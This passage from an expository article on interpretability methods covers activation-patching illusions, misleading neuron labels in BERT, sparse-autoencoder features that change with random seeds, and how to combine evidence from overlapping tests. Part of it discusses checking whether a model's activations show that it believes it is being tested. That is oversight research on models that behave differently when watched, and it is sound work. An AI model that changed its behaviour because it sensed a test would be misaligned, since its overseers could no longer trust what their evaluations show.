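Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should name Mary. They searched one MLP layer for a direction encoding which name came first, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task. Copying only the activation's component along the best direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while copying the layer's whole activation slightly increased it.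 When copying one direction has a much larger effect than copying the whole activation, the direction may be affecting the output through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

They then removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, and the effect of the edit fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same step reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the model favored the wrong name on average after the edit. They argue that edits to the residual stream are less prone to this problem.

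Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that this check can fail a correct explanation. In the tiny network, they apply it to h₃, which carries the input. Keeping only the part of that direction that affects the output moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. However, Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length 1 in their experiments. Doing that here brings the output to 5 for both h₃ and the misleading direction, so the check can't distinguish them in a network with a single output. It can be more informative in GPT-2 Small, where the layer has 768 outputs.

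The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP edits changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues take as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that several parts of a network often contribute to the same function, so a part is important if editing it consistently removes half of a preference, even if that edit alone can't change the answer.

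Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common edits often push activations outside the range a model produces naturally. This can be harmless, or it can trigger a mechanism the model never uses on its own. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that nobody knows which edits to a real network succeed for the right reason, so there is also no answer key for testing a method that sorts good edits from bad ones. In the reward experiment, Opus 4.6 still gave a number every time, which shows that steering hadn't badly disrupted it, but the odd answers could still have come from a mechanism it doesn't naturally use.

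### One neuron with three meanings

Examples can mislead too. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, it responded most strongly to ones that began with dates and described historical events, and in novels, to ones about people taking things out of bags and pockets. Someone who used only one of these datasets would probably have been confident in the wrong label.

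Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of those from random directions, and 14% of those made of random sentences. A readable pattern is therefore poor evidence that a direction is special. Later tests of dictionaries with random parts found the same.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of BERT's representation space, so the neighbours found along the same direction differ between datasets. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. A label that holds across them could still be too broad or too narrow, but it is less likely to apply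 to only one dataset.

### Training the dictionary again

A feature might also be an accident of the SAE's training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds and paired their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a smaller model, shared 42%.

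Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings. In a comparison of two seeds, one feature without a close match responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trained a single SAE could miss such a feature by chance, or find it and be unable to replicate it.

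Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature in one SAE reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average. The study used different models and dictionaries from those behind the lower figures and compared only decoder directions, so the results don't conflict. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones were active less often and usually responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity.

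Taken together, however, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, even though individual directions changed, so they were not simply noise. Similarly, the two Gaussian variables that no method could tell from a rotated pair span a fixed plane whose axes are arbitrary. If a candidate variable disappears with a new seed, researchers should check whether several features in the new SAE can together reproduce it before they discard it. A variable that reappears in every SAE is not an accident of the random start, but it could still be a mistake caused by assumptions that all the SAEs share.

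Verbalizers also need to be checked across training seeds. Bazzani and Mossing trained each of their NLAs three times with different seeds. On their test of whether descriptions reveal that a model knows it has invented something, results varied so much between copies that they didn't use the test to compare NLA designs.

### When two tests count as one

Evidence for an unfamiliar variable will usually come from several imperfect tests. The strength of the combined evidence depends on whether the tests' errors are independent.

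Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidate variables, of which ten are real, and a test passes 50% of real candidates and 5% of false ones. The ratio of these two rates, called the likelihood ratio, is 10. It measures how strongly a pass favours the candidate. On average, five real candidates and about 50 false ones pass, so passing raises a candidate's chance of being real from 1% to about 9%.

A second test with the same rates and independent mistakes would pass half of the five real candidates and 5% of the 50 false ones. This leaves about 2.5 of each, so the chance rises to 50%. In general,

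odds after both tests = odds before × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

which here gives (1/99) × 10 × 10, or about 1 to 1. The second ratio has to be the one that applies to candidates that have already passed the first test. If the second test only repeats the first, everything that passed once passes again, the second ratio is 1, and the chance stays at 9%. Partly overlapping tests fall in between. A second ratio of 3, for example, would give 23%.

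SAEs, verbalizers and probes are only partly independent when they read the same activations. Denamganaï gives a formal reason. An activation can settle a claim only if the claim is true of every computation that could have produced that activation. If the same activation could arise whether or not the model believed it was being tested, no tool could settle the question from that activation, however many tools agreed. Beyond this shared limit, whether a second tool helps depends on the mistake in question:

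| Possible mistake | Tools it can mislead | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests look different from real use | All three | Prompts that vary appearance and context separately |
| The variable is at another layer or position | All three, if they read the same place | Reading other layers and positions |
| The verbalizer invents a detail | Verbalizers | An SAE feature or a probe for that detail |
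| The dictionary splits the variable up | SAEs | SAEs with other random seeds |
| The labelled examples are unusual | Probes | New examples from a different source |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported their NLA's descriptions, although the descriptions were often too specific for an exact comparison. This agreement makes it less likely that the verbalizer invented its main themes. It does little to show whether "this is a test" describes the model's belief or just how the prompt looks, because both tools would detect either one.

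A verbalizer may also duplicate evidence from outside the network through text inversion, in effect paraphrasing the text the network was given. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to such tools. If an investigator's suspicion came from reading the same transcript, the verbalizer's agreement adds almost no evidence.

The most useful second test is often one that doesn't involve activations. When Claude answered English prompts in Russian, the NLA's descriptions led researchers to predict that the training data contained translated prompts with untranslated answers. They searched the data and found such examples. A misleading cue in the prompts could have caused the same error in an NLA, an SAE and a probe, but it wouldn't explain why those examples were in the training data.
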